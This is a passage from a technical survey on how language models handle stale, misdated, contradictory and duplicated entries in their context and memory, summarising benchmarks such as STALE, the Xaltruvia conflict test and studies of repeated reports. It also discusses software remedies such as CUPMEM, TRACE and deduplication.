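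Some models handle outdated entries much better than others. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) describes a similar test of 39 models. Their average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. They recalled the first value more reliably, with 96% accuracy at 50 values and 25% at 300. The paper also gives a combined score of up to about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values. OpenAI's o1 was among the best for first values, with 186, but scored only 22 for latest values.

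Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted old values better, but Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relationship between size and resistance. Chattaraj and Raj suggest the relationship was weaker in their study because they tested a wider range of designs, particularly models that use only some of their parameters for each token. In both studies, context window size did not predict resistance.

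Recent reasoning models mostly avoid the simple version of this problem. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o gave an obsolete one in 32 of 36 cases even when it reasoned briefly first, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Guo and colleagues also tested four reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on purchasing and scheduling decisions whose constraints changed repeatedly. Each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The other responses were cut off, malformed or missing, so no model acted on an old constraint in any readable response.

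The same paper reports that much newer models fail on complex logs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 read a record of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds among 16 slots. Some operations were cancelled or happened only in a test copy. When asked what one slot now contained, Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Opus in 18. Nine more responses reached the output limit before giving an answer. Both models were right in all 40 cases when the prompt simply listed the final contents.

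These failures probably come more from long calculations than from a pull towards old values. In one failed case, Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then misread one. If a trace took 250 moves and each had a 0.2% chance of error, about 60% of traces would succeed, close to Opus's 58% on the answers it finished. All 13 of its wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot, but after so many moves almost every item would have been there at some point. A current summary would help greatly here because the model would not have to do the calculation.

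Telling a model to ignore old values works less well. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art". After 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and wrong answers clustered around the values just before the instruction. They got better results by inserting a fake exchange, in which a user asked for all the current values and an assistant supplied them, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it usually did after 30 to 45. But this method encourages the model to disregard everything before the fake exchange, including facts that are still true.

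Mentioning an old value to rule it out can also do harm. Guo and colleagues included a sentence saying that "visual" was an earlier choice of learning style and no longer current. When they moved that sentence closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never did so in either position. For a small model, then, "production runs 2.4" is a safer entry than "production no longer runs 2.3".

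### When an old note looks new

Dates helped in Murshed's experiment because they were correct. Hu and Ramachandran tested misleading dates in 150 scenarios they call the Safety suite. The prompt always contained the current value, such as a calendar entry for Room B, under the label "current context". Without a stored note, all four Qwen3 models were right at least 98% of the time, so any substantial drop after adding a note was net harm.

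A plain note giving Room A misled the smallest model in 19% of cases and the other three in none. The researchers then made the note look more current in three steps, for example by giving it a newer date. At the last step, the models relied on the note in 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of cases, from smallest to largest. The accuracy of the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, fell to zero.

To find out which features caused this, Hu and Ramachandran varied four of them independently. They labeled the stale entry as a note or left the label off, dated it after or before the current entry, gave it an official or ordinary source, and placed it first or last. This produced 16 versions of each scenario. A feature's effect is the average reliance in the eight versions with it minus the average in the eight without it.

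| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove its label | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it newer than the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Give it an official source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Place it first instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The table gives the change in reliance in percentage points. Putting a newer date on the stale note increased reliance on it most in the two larger models, probably because they read dates better. In a separate check, they identified the dates correctly. This skill would help them when the dates are right. Their reliance jumped as soon as the stale note was dated one day later than the current entry, and a wider gap made little further difference. Putting the label back on the note removed the jump.

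Ordinary software can accidentally give an outdated entry a later date than a current one. If it had written E2, the digest that copies E1, on Thursday instead of Tuesday, E2 would be dated later than E4 but still give version 2.3. A model that relies on the latest date would then give the wrong version. Software can avoid this by recording both when it wrote the summary and when someone last checked the value.

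Some of these errors are debatable, because the benchmark always treats the calendar as correct, while a person might reasonably believe a newer note saying the meeting has moved. The results show that a newer date can lead a model to choose an entry over one marked as current, but they don't show that this choice is always unreasonable.

The effect of position depended on model size. Placing the stale note first made the smallest Qwen3 model more likely to follow it and the two largest less likely. In the Llama family, position had no clear effect on the smallest model, while the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also relied less on a stale note that came first. The reversal is therefore specific to Qwen3, but the larger models in both families tended to favour the later entry, as Murshed found with Qwen2.5-14B. For models like these, it makes sense to put versions of the same fact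 in chronological order, with the newest last.

Hu and Ramachandran also compared ways of presenting the conflict:

| Presentation | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries, unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Both entries, each with its source and date | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Stale entry removed in advance | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding sources and dates to the entries helped every model, but the two smaller ones still failed in more than a fifth of cases. Removing the stale entry worked best at every size, but the experimenters already knew which entry was stale, and real software has to find that out. When a note was dated one day later than the current entry, marking the current entry as authoritative reduced the two larger models' reliance on the note by 42 and 33 points but had little effect on the smaller models. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative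 source helped little and sometimes made results worse.

The study covers only small models, and even among those, size does not have a consistent effect. In the Llama family, a newer date raised reliance by 53 points at 3 billion parameters and by 41 at 8 billion. The current value was also fixed text in the prompt, whereas a working agent could have queried the calendar again. The paper reports that longer reasoning did not help, but it tested this only on the Benefit suite, where the correct value was missing and reasoning could not have recovered it. The study did not test whether a leading model with reasoning turned on would rely on a misdated note.

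### Changes that nobody states

Comparing dates doesn't help if no entry gives the new value. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this case. In its main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that later plans the user's commute should take the injury into account.

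The benchmark contains 400 scenarios of two kinds. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg undermines the cycling commute. The researchers hid both messages among unrelated conversations, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three separate questions about each scenario:

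- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a question with a false premise, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week.

Another model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for direct conflicts and then for propagated ones.

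| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models without added software. It usually identified the change when asked about it directly, but when a question assumed the old situation, it often answered as if that were still true. Almost every system found propagated conflicts harder than direct ones.

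Failure to retrieve the new message explains only part of this. LightMem, a memory system that the researchers examined closely, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions and 67.8% of the ordinary requests. Even with that evidence, it failed on 56% of the direct questions, 79% of the ordinary requests and 99% of the false-premise questions. The old entry had usually remained unchanged. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the conflicting old entry among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

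Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one scenario, a user has settled in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user has left Portland, but they might be on holiday. A sensible assistant could ask, and it's unclear how often the grader would accept that. The cycling case is stronger because the harm from ignoring the injury is obvious.

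*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes failures in which a model repeats an old result after one of the inputs has changed, even though the text states how the result depends on that input. In the billing example, a note could say that the support guide always matches the production version, and the model could still link to the guide for 2.3.

### Revising the store when news arrives

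Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMEM, which checks for outdated entries when it stores new information rather than when someone asks a question. After each conversation, a model extracts possible changes in the user's situation. The software then collects the old entries that those changes might affect, including entries on other subjects. If the user breaks a leg, for example, it collects entries about exercise and travel as well as health. For each old entry, a model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or record that the current value is unknown.

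The answering model can use active entries as current facts and stale ones only as history. If the current value is unknown, the software stops the model from basing its answer on the old one. Using GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

Most of that gain came from the direct questions and those with false premises. On ordinary requests, which are closest to daily use, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with the full history. Marking the cycling entry as stale stops the assistant from recommending a bike service plan, but the answering model still has to account for the broken leg when suggesting how to get to work. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini might use the same store better.

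*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models, two of them open, on the propagated half of the benchmark. In its modified setting, one agent leaves a team, four others continue the work, and the first then returns. With no special handling of old entries, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%, Qwen3.5-122B 28% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22%. Gemini 3 Flash is from Google's cheaper line, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged only 46% on propagated conflicts in the original test. The new setting was probably easier for the Gemini models, so the scores can't show how much newer models have improved. Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026.

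TRACE, the paper's own method, waits until the agent returns. One model call then lists recent events that might undermine an old entry, and another checks each suspected conflict before the entry can enter the prompt. This raised the three scores to between 52% and 89%. On a small subset with Qwen3.5-122B, CUPMEM scored 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for TRACE and 33.3% with no special handling. But CUPMEM used about 2 million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE and nine times as many as the simpler methods. An assistant that stores many conversations and answers few questions about them would waste most of those tokens.

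Deleting old entries freely takes less work but can be worse than leaving them alone. When Xiong and colleagues had the returning agent start with an empty store, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 70% to 9%. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* includes cases where the old answer is still correct and only a system that discards too much gets it wrong. The cycling entry could also become true again once the leg heals. Each STALE scenario contains only one change, so the benchmark doesn't test whether CUPMEM would restore the entry.

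## Contradictory entries

In the billing example, dates can't settle whether Ana (E6) or Ben (E7) is on call, because both entries are from Wednesday. Contradictions like this are common even in text that many people check. *Conflict Blindness*, a seminar talk by Kurfalı (2026), cites an estimate that 3.3% (±1.7 points) of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. Web searches return more contradictions. In *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, the retrieved paragraphs explicitly contradicted one another for 57.2% of 1,814 questions, with about ten paragraphs per question.

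### Five possible replies

| Response | Reply about the on-call engineer | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one silently | "Ana" | Something else in the prompt settles the matter, or the difference doesn't affect the answer |
| Combine them | "Ana and Ben" | Both entries can be true, as when two engineers share a shift |
| Report the disagreement | "The roster lists Ana, but a chat digest lists Ben" | A person will read the reply and can judge or try both |
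| Decline to answer | "I can't tell" | An agent would otherwise do something hard to undo, and has nobody to ask |
| Look it up | The model checks the live schedule first | A tool can reach the original source cheaply |

If no tool is available, reporting the contradiction is usually better than silently choosing an entry, because the report takes so little time to read. Suppose that calling the wrong engineer wastes 20 minutes and that the model picks the right one with probability p. A silent pick then wastes (1 − p) × 20 minutes on average, which is 10 minutes when p is 0.5 and 12 seconds when p is 0.99. Even 12 seconds is longer than it takes to read a second name. The calculation changes if a prompt contains dozens of trivial contradictions, since listing them all makes the answer hard to find. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, also match each type of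 conflict with its own desired response instead of applying a single rule.

### How often models report a conflict

Kurfalı uses "conflict blindness" for cases where a model receives incompatible evidence and returns one answer without mentioning the conflict. This differs from a hallucination, where nothing in the prompt supports the answer. The roster supports the reply "Ana", so software that only checks whether each answer has a source would accept it.

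In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) measured how often this happens. They inserted three incompatible statements into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, then asked a question such as "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?" The country and the three candidate capitals (Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth) were invented, so a model had no good reason to prefer one capital over another. They varied the statements' order, location and repetition, and the topic of the surrounding text, in 1,764 arrangements. The prompt gave no warning of a conflict and ended with the word "Answer:". The table shows five of the ten models that completed the test.

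| Model | One name | Several names | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Average of all ten | 82.6% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

The last column includes replies that the information was missing, so not every reply counted there shows that the model noticed a conflict. The average also leaves out the two strongest models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In a trial with the first 50 texts, they consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to commit to one answer. The researchers then dropped them from the full test, partly to save money.

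A newer test suggests that the wording of the request matters as much as the model. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 and 11 other models collections of up to 34 news articles. Two of the articles identified the same person by role, such as the original lead vocalist of an invented band, but gave different surnames. The question ended with "Answer with only the full name." None of the 12 models gave both names in more than 1.2% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave both in 2 of 3,000 replies when the text was 1,000 words long and in 23 of 3,000 when it was 25,000 words long.

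That last instruction doesn't allow the model to explain a disagreement. Without it, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 replies to the short texts (37%) and a single name in the rest. GPT-5-nano went from 1 reply with both names to 367, but with 25,000 words it still gave both only 12 times. So GPT-5.2 could report many of the conflicts it had previously left out. Software often asks for one value in a fixed format, for example to fill a field called "on_call". A second field for conflicting values would at least let the model report them.

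Surprisingly, GPT-4.1 detected the conflict consistently in 2025, while the newer GPT-5.2 detected it about a third of the time. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The Wikipedia test used three competing statements, placed side by side in some layouts, while the news test used two names in separate articles. The 50 texts in the trial may also have been unrepresentative of the full 1,764.

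Both studies probably underestimate what a current assistant can do. Östling and Kurfalı ran every reasoning model at its lowest effort setting, and GPT-5.2 is now a year old. Neither study tested a Claude or Gemini model. In Chroma's experiments with competing sentences, Claude models withheld answers more often than GPT models, so rates measured on one company's models may not apply to another's.

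### Asking the model to look for contradictions

Models find more contradictions when they are told to look for them. Östling and Kurfalı describe a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues, who told leading models to search documents for inconsistencies and let them reason at length. The best models found about 60% of the contradictions the researchers had inserted. On naturally occurring contradictions, precision was about 50%, so about half of the passages the models flagged were false alarms.

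The two studies used different texts, models and amounts of reasoning, so the difference between 37% and 60% doesn't measure the effect of the instruction. Measuring that would require running the same prompts with and without a request to flag contradictions. The results do suggest that a general request will catch many conflicts, miss a large share and produce enough false alarms to annoy people.

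A full search also requires comparing every pair of entries. For n entries that is n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 21 for the billing prompt, 190 for 20 entries and 19,900 for 200. Comparing pairs can still miss a conflict among three entries. For example, "Billing on call: Ana" and "Payments on call: Ben" are compatible until a third entry states that one engineer always covers both services.

If a user only wants to know whom to call, the model doesn't need to compare most of the entries. An instruction like "if entries disagree about the answer, give each version and its source" limits the search for conflicts to entries relevant to the question. It also specifies what the model should do when it finds a conflict, unlike a simple request to watch for contradictions.

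### What decides a silent choice

When a model gives only one of several conflicting answers, features unrelated to the truth can affect which one it chooses. In the Xaltruvia test, repeating a statement was the most consistent way to make models choose it. Position also mattered, but although the paper's abstract lists a bias towards recency, its results show no general preference for the last statement. For example, when the three statements were together at the start of the text, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing the last one were about an eighth of its odds of choosing the first. When they were spread out near the end, its odds of choosing the last one were about 14 times higher than its odds of choosing the first.

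The invented words also affected the choice. On the geography question, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were 0.08 times its odds of choosing Dralveth, while Qwen2.5-3B's were 1.7 times. A model could therefore prefer "Ana" to "Ben" because of the names alone. A model's written justification offers little reassurance, since Qwen2.5-32B, given two arrangements of the same document, defended one choice because the statement came last and another because the statement appeared most often.

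When a team keeps notes in more than one language, the language of an entry can determine which of two contradictory entries a model uses. Östling and Kurfalı gave models each pair of conflicting names twice, in two articles in different languages, and swapped the languages the second time. With 25,000 words of English and Russian news, GPT-5.2 chose the name from the English article both times in 80 of 120 comparisons, and from the Russian article both times in 6. The other models also tended to disfavour Russian, although they could generally retrieve a Russian fact when no other article contradicted it. Many models favoured articles in the language of the question.

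The paper downplays this effect, concluding that something other than language decided at least 90% of cases. It reached that figure by mistakenly dividing the count for one pair of languages by 1,200, the number of comparisons across all ten pairs, instead of by 120, the number for each pair.

Researchers don't yet know why models so often fail to mention the conflict. Kurfalı lists three possibilities: the model never represents the conflict internally, it represents the conflict early and then loses it, or some other feature, such as repetition, overrides it. The experiment by Guo and colleagues best fits the third, because when Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the current one could usually still be recovered from its internal state. That shows only that the current value was still present, not that the model registered the conflict.

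### Relevance and credibility

A person choosing between the roster and the chat digest would probably ask which is more reliable. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether models respond to signs of credibility. They collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and showed a model one passage arguing yes and one arguing no. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer, with each pair shown in both orders.

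Placing "The following text is about the question:" and then the question at the top of a passage raised its win rate substantially, although this added no evidence. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more confident, made little difference or lowered the win rate. The models relied heavily on how closely a passage matched the question and largely ignored the signs of quality that people look for.

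Ignoring credibility cues such as references isn't always a mistake, because anyone can add a reference to a false claim. Being swayed by a sentence that only repeats the question is harder to defend. The experiment also left out web addresses and publication dates, so it tested credibility cues in the text itself, not the publisher's reputation. If models also favor stored entries that repeat the question, they could trust a chat digest headed "Who is on call for billing tonight?" over an official roster headed "Rota, week 23".

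The models in that study, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, date from 2023. Newer work shows that a stated source does have some influence. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that characteristics of the source affect which of two conflicting claims a model accepts, though repetition can reverse the preference. In Hu and Ramachandran's experiments, an official source had a modest effect. When the dates favoured neither entry, this effect was smaller but grew with model size. These studies compared the source with cues such as repetition or a newer date, so they don't show whether relevance matters more than credibility.

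### When an entry contradicts the model's training

An entry can also conflict with something the model learned in training. For example, a project note might give a different latest version of a public software library, or a different usual dose of a drug. This can't happen with the billing roster, which the model never saw in training. Some experiments, such as the *Marriage of Figaro* test by Poikarayil and colleagues, mix the two kinds of conflict.

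Early research worried that models would ignore the prompt. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". The researchers measured this with a memorisation ratio,

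M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of replies giving the original answer and p_s is the share giving the substitute. The model was T5, an early language model that they had trained further to answer questions. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions and up to 75% after training on another. The ratio rose with size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. Training on altered passages brought the problem down to a negligible level.

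Later models followed the prompt more readily. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) summarises 2024 work by Xie and colleagues and others, which found that models can accept outside facts when the text is coherent and unambiguous. By then the opposite error, accepting false text, had become a concern. *ClashEval* (2024) tested six leading models, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, with errors planted in the supporting text. The models replaced their own correct answer with the false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the planted value was wildly wrong or when they had been confident in their first answer. A slightly wrong drug dose is therefore more dangerous, because it looks plausible.

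No fixed preference for the prompt or for training can be right in every case. Let q be the probability that an entry is right and t the probability that what the model learned is right. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the odds in favour of the entry are

q(1 − t) / [t(1 − q)]

so the model should follow whichever source is more reliable. Suppose entries are right 90% of the time, and the model's knowledge was 99% reliable when its training ended. For a fact that never changes, such as the boiling point of a chemical, the odds are 11 to 1 against the entry. For a fact with a 15% chance of changing each year, such as who runs a company, t falls to about 0.72 after two years, and the odds become about 3.6 to 1 in the entry's favour. For the latest version of a library that changes every month, the model's knowledge would be almost worthless by then. The numbers are invented,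 but they show why following the prompt is right for a fresh status report and can be wrong for a note that misstates a settled fact.

It is unclear whether models update their answers about changing facts more readily than their answers about fixed ones, as they should. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) compares two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. DYNAMICQA found that supporting text was less likely to change a model's answer about a changing fact than about a fixed one, while MULAN found changing facts easier to update. The two datasets defined change differently. DYNAMICQA estimated it from how often people edited a Wikipedia page, so many of its "changing" facts had stayed the same. Both studies used only models with about 7 billion parameters.

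Instructing a model to always trust the entries can also make some answers worse. *Task Matters* (2026) found that repeating a claim or adding an explanation of it made open models rely more on the prompt. This helped with tasks that the prompt alone could answer but hurt on tasks that needed knowledge from training. An assistant could therefore have a separate rule for each kind of task. It should rely on the entries for the team's own rosters, deployments and preferences. If a project note gives a drug dose that differs from the one the model learned, the assistant should mention the difference and check a current reference before anyone uses either figure.

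## Duplicated entries

In the billing example, the deploy summary (E1), ticket digest (E2) and handover note (E3) all rest on a single check of the production system, made on Monday. Assistants easily accumulate copies like these, because a session summary, a project note and a weekly digest can all draw on the same line of the same log. Retrieval software that combines keyword search with search by meaning can add more, because it may find the same passage both ways and put it in the prompt twice. Copying is common outside assistants too. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) matched 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet.

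An exact copy repeats an earlier entry's wording, and a paraphrase repeats its content in other words. Only an independent confirmation checks the fact again, as when a second engineer queries the production system. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the newspaper to check it. The paper adds an intermediate case, in which he buys two newspapers that both relied on one wire-service report. This is stronger evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker than two reports with separate sources.

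### What a second report is worth

Suppose versions 2.3 and 2.4 seem equally likely at first, and a report of the version is right 65% of the time. One report of 2.3 raises its odds to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86 to 1. Three independent reports raise them to 1.86³, or about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86.5%, whereas three copies of one report leave the probability at 65%.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the intermediate cases, where reports share a source but each adds some information of its own. If the correlation between the reports' errors is 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.70 independent ones, and the probability is 74%. At a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.27, and the probability is 69%.

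A model that treats E1, E2 and E3 as independent counts three reports of 2.3 against one of 2.4. If all four are equally reliable, the odds favour 2.3 by 1.86², or 3.4 to 1. E1, E2 and E3 should count as one report, which leaves one report for each value, so 2.4 should be chosen because E4 is later.

### Copies of an uncontested fact

Duplicate documents have little effect on answers when nothing else in the prompt contradicts them. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small models 1,900 questions about invented events, so the models could not know the answers from training. Without documents, the models got 2–4% right. The researchers then supplied one to five documents of about 500 words. These were copies of one document, paraphrases of it by another model, or documents of different genres, such as a news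 report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. GPT-4o could answer the question from each original document alone.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

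Most of the score differences between one document and several copies or paraphrases of it were not statistically significant, and the few that were went in both directions. For example, the smallest model gained 3 or 4 points from two or three copies, while the 3-billion-parameter model lost 3 points with five. Replacing the original document with a single paraphrase lowered every model's score by 2 to 6 points, which fits the earlier evidence that rewriting loses detail.

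Five documents of different genres led to higher accuracy than five copies of one document, by 12 to 25 percentage points (a relative gain of 17% to 47%). Ross and colleagues attribute this to diversity itself. A simpler explanation is that five different documents are more likely to include one that the model can process easily. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 80% when the only document was an encyclopedia entry and 53% when it was a social media post. Every group of five genres included an encyclopedia entry, and the three larger models were about as accurate with that entry alone as with all five documents (82–85%, on a somewhat different set of questions).

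The gain appeared even when no document contained the answer's exact words. On 252 such questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.7% with one document, 42.9% with five copies of it and 64.7% with versions in five genres. A second account of a fact can therefore help even if it adds no new fact, whereas wording that the model failed to interpret is just as hard to interpret when repeated.

### Copies on one side of a dispute

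Repetition has more effect when the model has some reason to give a different answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web passages for each. For 200 of these questions, Naphade had models answer without any passages, then gave them up to ten that all opposed their answer. The passages were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single document.

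| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did, but only with enough passages. With one or two passages, distinct documents changed more of Llama-3.1-70B's answers.

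This comparison may overstate the effect of paraphrases relative to distinct documents. The collection has fewer than five passages on each side of an average question, but a model can paraphrase one passage any number of times. If the distinct documents ran out first, part of the gap comes from the larger number of paraphrases. A changed answer also isn't necessarily worse, since people disagree about the right answers to these questions.

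The effect was weaker when the prompt began with one passage for each side. Models changed their answers less often, and distinct documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did. Some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain cases. Llama-3.1-70B was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the opening passage supporting it came before the opposing one. Hu and Ramachandran, however, found that larger models tended to favour the later of two conflicting entries, so neither position is safe for every model.

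*Whose Facts Win?* separated the effect of additional sources from the effect of repeated text. Thirteen open models had to choose between two values for a fact about an invented person or thing, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. Most models preferred the agency at first. Adding an identical table of facts from a second social media user shifted the models' preference toward the social media value by 33.9 points on average. Repeating the table from the same user shifted it by 30.0 points, while naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.2 points. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text. An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually too little to restore the original preference. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning first.

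Metales and colleagues found a similar effect when models judged whether a claim was true. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and presented each in one news report or in three identical reports from different invented outlets. Llama-3.2-3B accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three. For phi4, which has 14 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

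The models had no information that could show these claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people about as often. The mistake is that they accepted a claim more often after three copies of a report than after one. Different outlet names contributed to this increase. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama-3.2-3B accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. E2 and E3 resemble the more misleading case of copies from different outlets, because each has its own title and apparent origin.

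Acceptance did not always rise with more copies. With ten copies, it fell back to 44% for Llama-3.2-3B and 50% for phi4. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found diminishing returns, with successive pieces of evidence having a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

### Telling the model which entries are copies

Some models adjust when the prompt identifies the copies, though they can overreact. Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and should count as one source. Llama-3.2-3B and phi4 accepted about as many claims as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none, although it had accepted 64% after a single report without the note. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person, so it apparently took the note as a warning about the story instead of counting the three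 reports as one.

The best newer models can calculate a probability from overlapping reports almost perfectly if they have all the inputs. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was, which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave a probability within 0.001 of the exact answer in at least 2,974 of 2,976 cases. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones, when the right weight was 1.

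Telling models to count only the earliest report from each source reduced Haiku's mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.001 when the later reports added nothing. When the reports were independent, the same instruction tripled Haiku's error, from 0.014 to 0.043, because it made Haiku discard real evidence. Opus and Sol had almost no error without the instruction, so it could only make them worse, and it raised their error to 0.044 when the reports were independent.

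The two leading models were less exact when the prompt described the correlation only in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. The billing prompt contains even less information, because nothing in E2 or E3 shows that they came from E1. A strong model may be able to discount a copied entry, but only if it can identify the entry as a copy.

### Asking the model which entry mattered

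After a wrong answer, an engineer might ask the assistant which entry caused it. Naphade tested such self-reports on 200 questions by giving Llama-3.1-70B all the passages and prompting it to name the one whose removal would change its answer most. Naphade then removed each passage in turn and measured the change in the model's probability of answering yes. The model named the right passage on 26% of the questions. Guessing among nine passages would succeed about 11% of the time, so the reports contained some information but were usually wrong.

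The task itself may be part of the difficulty. If several passages have almost the same influence, picking the most influential one is close to guesswork, even for a model with perfect knowledge of itself. The study also tested only Llama-3.1-70B on this task, and newer models might do better.

Duplicates can also make the removal test misleading. Suppose the assistant answers 2.3 because that version appears three times, in E1, E2 and E3. If the engineer removes one entry at a time, the other two remain, so the answer may stay the same and each entry may appear harmless. To find the cause, the engineer has to remove all three together.

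### Removing exact copies

Software can easily delete exact copies by comparing passages byte by byte and keeping one of each. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) measured how much text this removes. In academic search collections containing 22.2 million passages, it removed only 0.16%. In a small collection made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles and research papers, plus posts from question-and-answer sites, it removed 24%.

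The study's highest figure, 80%, comes from 5,000 real chats, but it includes the whole history again each time the software resends it. Most of that repetition is between one request and the next, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of a typical prompt is duplicated.

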